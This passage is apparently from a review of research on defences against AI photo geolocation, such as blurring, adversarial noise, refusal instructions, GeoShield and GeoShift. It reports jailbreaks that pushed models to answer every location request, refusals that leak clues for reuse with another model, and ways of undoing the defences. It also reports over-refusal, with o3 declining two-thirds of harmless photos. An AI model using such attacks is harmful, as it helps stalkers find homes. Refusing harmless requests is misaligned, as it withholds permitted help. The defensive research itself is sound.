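Like ClueMiner's counts, these percentages are based on what a model wrote. Comparing precise answers with rough ones makes them more informative, but a photo with a readable sign may be easy to locate for other reasons, such as being taken in a busy commercial street. Shi and colleagues tested the idea more directly with GeoShift, a defence that edits the small details and leaves the broad scenery unchanged.

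## Defences: what Luo's team tested and what others have built since

The company that runs a model can limit location leakage by making the model decline, and the person who shares a photo can alter it so that a model guesses wrongly. Luo and colleagues tested five defences, covering both approaches, and endorsed none of them. Their only constructive suggestion, which draws on the masking trials of April 2025, is that hiding text and distinctive street features may be one feasible way to prevent unwanted geolocation.

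### Screening, blurring and noise

Llama Guard 4 is a Meta model that labels text and images together as safe or unsafe. The team gave it DoxBench photos with a plain question about where they were taken, and it labelled every input safe, including the photos of people at home. A filter that checked for a street address in the reply from the model guessing the location might do better, but the team reports no such test.

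For the blurring test, the researchers hid location clues by hand and compared the answers of o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro before and after. On average, the share of photos the models located precisely fell from about 37% to 10.6%. Luo and colleagues call the effect limited because the models still located some photos, but a drop of about 70% would matter to someone about to post a selfie. The effect varied by model, with GPT-4.1's rate falling from 15% to zero and Gemini's from 50% to 25%.

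The percentages are consistent with a set of only about 20 photos, and these were unusually easy to locate. Before the blurring, o3's median error on them was 240 m, compared with 5.5 km on the main set. Blurring may protect a photo less when many weak clues in it point to the same place.

A later test by Shi and colleagues supports that concern. As a baseline for their own defence, they removed or painted over revealing clues, as Luo's team suggests, then ran their GeoTrace attack on the edited photos. The protection was modest. GPT-5-mini placed 10.86% of the photos within 1 km, down from 16.95%, and its accuracy within 25 km hardly changed.

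Adversarial noise is a pattern of small pixel changes calculated to disrupt a model's output. Luo's team calculated the noise on an open model, MiniGPT-4, to make that model refuse, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255. They then tested five altered photos on the same three commercial models. Before the alteration, Gemini had located all five within 564 m and o3 had located two. Afterwards, no model located any.

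Luo and colleagues still judge the protection poor, because the models gave addresses for 60% to 80% of the altered photos. But they count wrong addresses as leaks, and the median errors were between 37 and 93 km. Their stronger objection is that, after the alteration, o3 and Gemini also failed all five ordinary tasks the team set, such as reading a road sign or naming the make of a car.

The team added Gaussian noise, which is random grain, at increasing strengths to 50 photos from each risk level and tested o3 on them. At a strength of 0.5, the noise substantially protected photos at levels 2 and 3, which show homes, but GLARE rose slightly at level 1. The team says this strength preserves reasonable image quality, but the photos would have been very grainy if 1.0 stands for the full range from black to white, as is usual in the software the team used.

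More noise did not always give more protection. In one photo, moderate noise made o3 misread two street names and give a wrong location. With heavier noise, it relied on other clues instead of the signs, and its accuracy partly recovered. In another photo, a distinctive rock formation revealed the location even at the maximum noise strength.

### An instruction to refuse

The fifth defence was a system instruction, which a model receives before the user's question. It described the three risk levels and told the model to refuse location questions about photos that fitted any of them. The table shows the share of photos for which each model gave a checkable address, first without the instruction and then with it.

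| Model | Harmless photos | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% → 32% | 92% → 8% | 100% → 2% | 88% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% → 82% | 88% → 62% | 68% → 4% | 70% → 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% → 98% | 96% → 78% | 98% → 78% | 100% → 54% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that such instructions often block harmless requests while letting risky ones through. Given these instructions, o3 stopped answering for two-thirds of the harmless photos, while GPT-4.1 still gave an address for more than half of the level 3 photos.

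Gemini's result is much better than this conclusion implies. The instruction removed 94% of its level 2 answers and 86% of its level 3 answers, along with about one in six harmless ones. It gave little protection to people photographed away from home, but it is a promising first attempt at keeping home addresses private, especially as the team reports only one wording. The test did not include users who try to get round the instruction, so it shows only how the models respond to a plain question.

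A larger weakness is that the person in the photo has no control over the instruction. OpenAI or Google could add it to their own chatbots, and a business could add it to an app built on their models. But someone who uses a model through its API can usually write their own system instruction, and anyone running an open model can leave it out.

### Refusals that give away clues

Some companies have since made their models more cautious. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for locations in three ways, requesting coordinates, an address, or a list of clues followed by addresses. Claude answered only 29% of the requests for coordinates, but it gave an address more often.

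Even when the models refused, they generated more than 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning on average, and over 94% of the refusals described location clues in detail. One of the three questions had asked for clues, which explains some of these descriptions but is unlikely to explain such a high figure. An attacker could pass these clues to another model, as in GeoMiner.

The team's jailbreaks raised the response rates of GPT-5 and Claude to 100% in one trial, and to 91% and 83% respectively on the level 3 photos. Refusals may still deter a casual user who asks only once, but they offer much less protection against a determined stalker.

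### Judging the context

A ban on all location questions would also block beneficial uses. Wang and colleagues mention faster disaster response and better navigation as benefits of image geolocation.

In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue that models should instead use what the photo shows to decide how much location detail to disclose. Contextual integrity is the principle that information should be shared in ways that fit the setting it came from. A model following it might name the square in a tourist photo but only the country for a photo taken at someone's home.

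Their benchmark, VLM-GEOPRIVACY, uses real images and tests whether a model chooses a level of detail that fits the social norms of the scene. The team evaluated 14 leading models and found them poorly aligned with people's privacy expectations. The models often disclosed too much in sensitive settings, and prompt-based attacks could make them disclose more.

However, the picture does not show whether the user is its owner or a stalker. A model that relies on the image alone has to treat both the same way, and users can lie to a model that also considers their explanation. So a model that judges the context may often still refuse to locate photos of homes.

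Training or adjusting models to make these judgements can also harm their other abilities. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) presents a method that lowered scores on general image-question tests by less than 3% in 11 of 12 settings, and by 4.29% in the worst. It also compares the method with putting a written privacy policy in the prompt, which is relevant to Luo's fifth test. On a benchmark of questions about text in images, an older open model called InstructBLIP scored 10.65% with the policy and 29.15% with the new method. Instructions can therefore make a model less useful even for questions unrelated to location.

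### GeoShield and ReasonBreak

Changing a photo before posting it could work against any model, including open ones that never refuse, though it cannot protect copies that are already online. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, developed a more targeted form of adversarial noise for this purpose. It relies on encoders, which turn pictures and text into lists of numbers called features, so that a picture and a matching description get similar features. The method has three steps:

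1. GPT-4o describes the photo without mentioning anything that suggests a place. Subtracting the features of this description from those of the photo leaves an estimate of the geographic part: geographic features ≈ photo features − description features.
2. A model names objects that could reveal the location, such as a TV tower, and an object detector finds them in the picture.
3. Over 200 rounds, the software adjusts the pixels to move the photo's features away from the geographic part and the revealing objects, and towards the place-free description.

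GeoShield changes no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255, half of what Luo's team allowed. It cannot inspect commercial models, so it uses three open encoders as stand-ins and relies on the changes working on commercial models too. On Street View images, it cut the share placed within 1 km of the true location from 7.3% to 1.1% for GPT-4o, but only from 8.7% to 4.7% for Gemini 2.5.

Wang and colleagues compared GeoShield with their own defence and found it much less effective than Liu and colleagues had reported. In Liu's tests on Street View images, GeoShield cut the share of GPT-4.1's guesses that were within 25 km of the true location from 23.2% to 3.6%. In Wang's tests, that share fell from 24.2% to 16.2%, and the share within 1 km did not fall. Wang's team had a rival method to promote, but they say they used GeoShield's official settings. Image size may explain part of the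 gap, since Liu's team shrank their test photos to 640 × 640 pixels.

The same comparison covers ReasonBreak, a method from another team that targets the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. It divides a photo into blocks and changes each one so that a model associates it with a misleading visual concept. The table gives the share of level 3 DoxBench photos that each model placed within 1 km, as measured by Wang's team. The last column shows the results for their own method.

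| Model | No defence | GeoShield | ReasonBreak | Diffusion method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 14.9% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 10.8% | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

ReasonBreak roughly halved the number of closest guesses for most models and beat GeoShield on all five models. Its results for Claude may be unreliable, because they match those of M-Attack, another method in the study, at four of the five distances measured. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

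### The Fudan diffusion method

Wang's team, based mainly at Fudan University, argues that pixel noise faces an unavoidable trade-off, since changes too small to see are often too weak to work. Their method uses a diffusion model instead, which creates pictures by removing noise in steps. It partly converts the photo to noise and then rebuilds it. At each step, a model called GeoCLIP, which matches photos to coordinates, measures how closely the picture resembles a chosen false location. The software then adjusts the picture to reduce this total:

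(1 − similarity to the false location) + penalty for roughness + penalty for changed edges

The penalties keep the altered photos close to the originals. Three evaluators gave the altered photos more than 4.85 out of 5 for both naturalness and similarity, and GPT-5's captions of them were almost as accurate as before. The team acknowledges that the method damages small text. Some of the protection may come from this damage, since small text is often a location clue.

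All five models placed fewer than 5% of the defended photos within 1 km in the main tests. The protection was weaker for the wider area, as Gemini still placed 46% of the level 3 photos within 25 km, down from 61%. According to the paper's introduction, the method pushes predictions more than 2,500 km from the truth, but only Qwen's guesses on Street View images moved that far on average. On the level 3 photos, the average shift was between 140 and 350 km.

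The team offers an optional step that repaints features such as houses and trees to hide the region or country as well. According to the introduction, this step reduces country-level accuracy to 20%. In the results tables, however, 20% is the figure for the ordinary repainting method used for comparison, and the lowest figure for the team's own version is 27%.

The team then tested ways of defeating the defence on its subset of the most fragile photos. Resizing and compressing the defended pictures raised the share that Claude located within 1 km from zero to 10%. Software designed to remove adversarial changes raised it to 13%. The team describes the set as 150 photos, but these percentages also fit a set of 30, in which case they represent only three and four photos. Because average errors rose slightly, the team concludes that compression does not weaken the defence, but for someone hiding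 a home address, the few very close guesses matter more than the average.

### GeoShift: replacing clues with false ones

Shi and colleagues designed GeoShift to make a photo's small details point to the wrong place. A model first chooses a false location with a similar climate, terrain and density of buildings. It then plans local edits, about three per photo on average, and an image editor carries them out. The plan can include a faint watermark naming the false place.

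With Gemini-3-Flash planning the edits, the share of photos that the same model could place within 1 km fell from 25.71% to 3.81%. Within 25 km it fell from 58.48% to 12.00%, and the median error rose from 9 km to 1,156 km. GPT-5-mini's share within 1 km fell from 16.95% to 2.48%. The team ran these tests itself, on different photos from Wang's main ones, so the scores can't show which of the two defences is better.

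The false clues appear to work better together than separately. The watermark alone reduced the share of GPT-5-mini's guesses within 1 km of the true location only to 15.62%. Using an image generator to make the whole picture resemble the false place reduced that share to 9.52%, but distorted the photo much more.

Shi and colleagues also argue that noise designed for particular models may stop working as new ones appear, while a changed sign misleads any model that reads it. GeoShield's weak results on Claude Opus 4.5 are consistent with this argument. Compression barely affected GeoShift's protection within 1 km.

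The team tested attackers who know how GeoShift works. The most successful asked Gemini-3-Flash for three possible locations, at least one of which was within 1 km of the correct one for 9.02% of the photos. Some of that increase probably comes from having three guesses, which would help even without a defence. In 65% of the cases where the defence failed, the attacking model detected conflicting clues and rejected the false ones. Most of the other failures involved photos with a distinctive feature that small edits could not disguise. If GeoShift gave several photos from the same place different false locations, the conflicts could be easier to spot. The team proposes using one false location for the whole set but has not tested this.

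GeoShift's main drawback is that it falsifies the photo. In a published example, it renames a ship, changes "Berkeley" to "Sydney" on a sign and replaces a US flag with an Australian one. The edited photo scores well on standard similarity measures, but friends who know the place would notice the changes, and strangers could be misled. Both tested versions also send the photo to Google's image editor, so the user must share it with one AI company to hide its location from others. The team suggests running everything on the user's own device, which would avoid this.

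### Who should provide the protection

Wang and colleagues suggest that social media platforms could alter photos before publishing them, with the user's consent. Their method takes about two minutes per photo on a high-end graphics card, so a large platform would need a much faster version. Shi and colleagues propose a simpler tool that warns people when a photo seems easy to locate and lets them decide whether to post it. Neither team has tested its proposal with users. A warning would leave the photo unaltered, so an attacker would have no changes to reverse, but it would protect only people who heed it.

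These proposals rely on platforms and the people at risk to act, rather than the companies whose models infer the locations. Privacy International's call for urgent attention to accountability is relevant here because people can't edit a photo of their house before a neighbour posts it. Only limits on the models themselves could help in that case, and an attacker can avoid those limits by using an open model.
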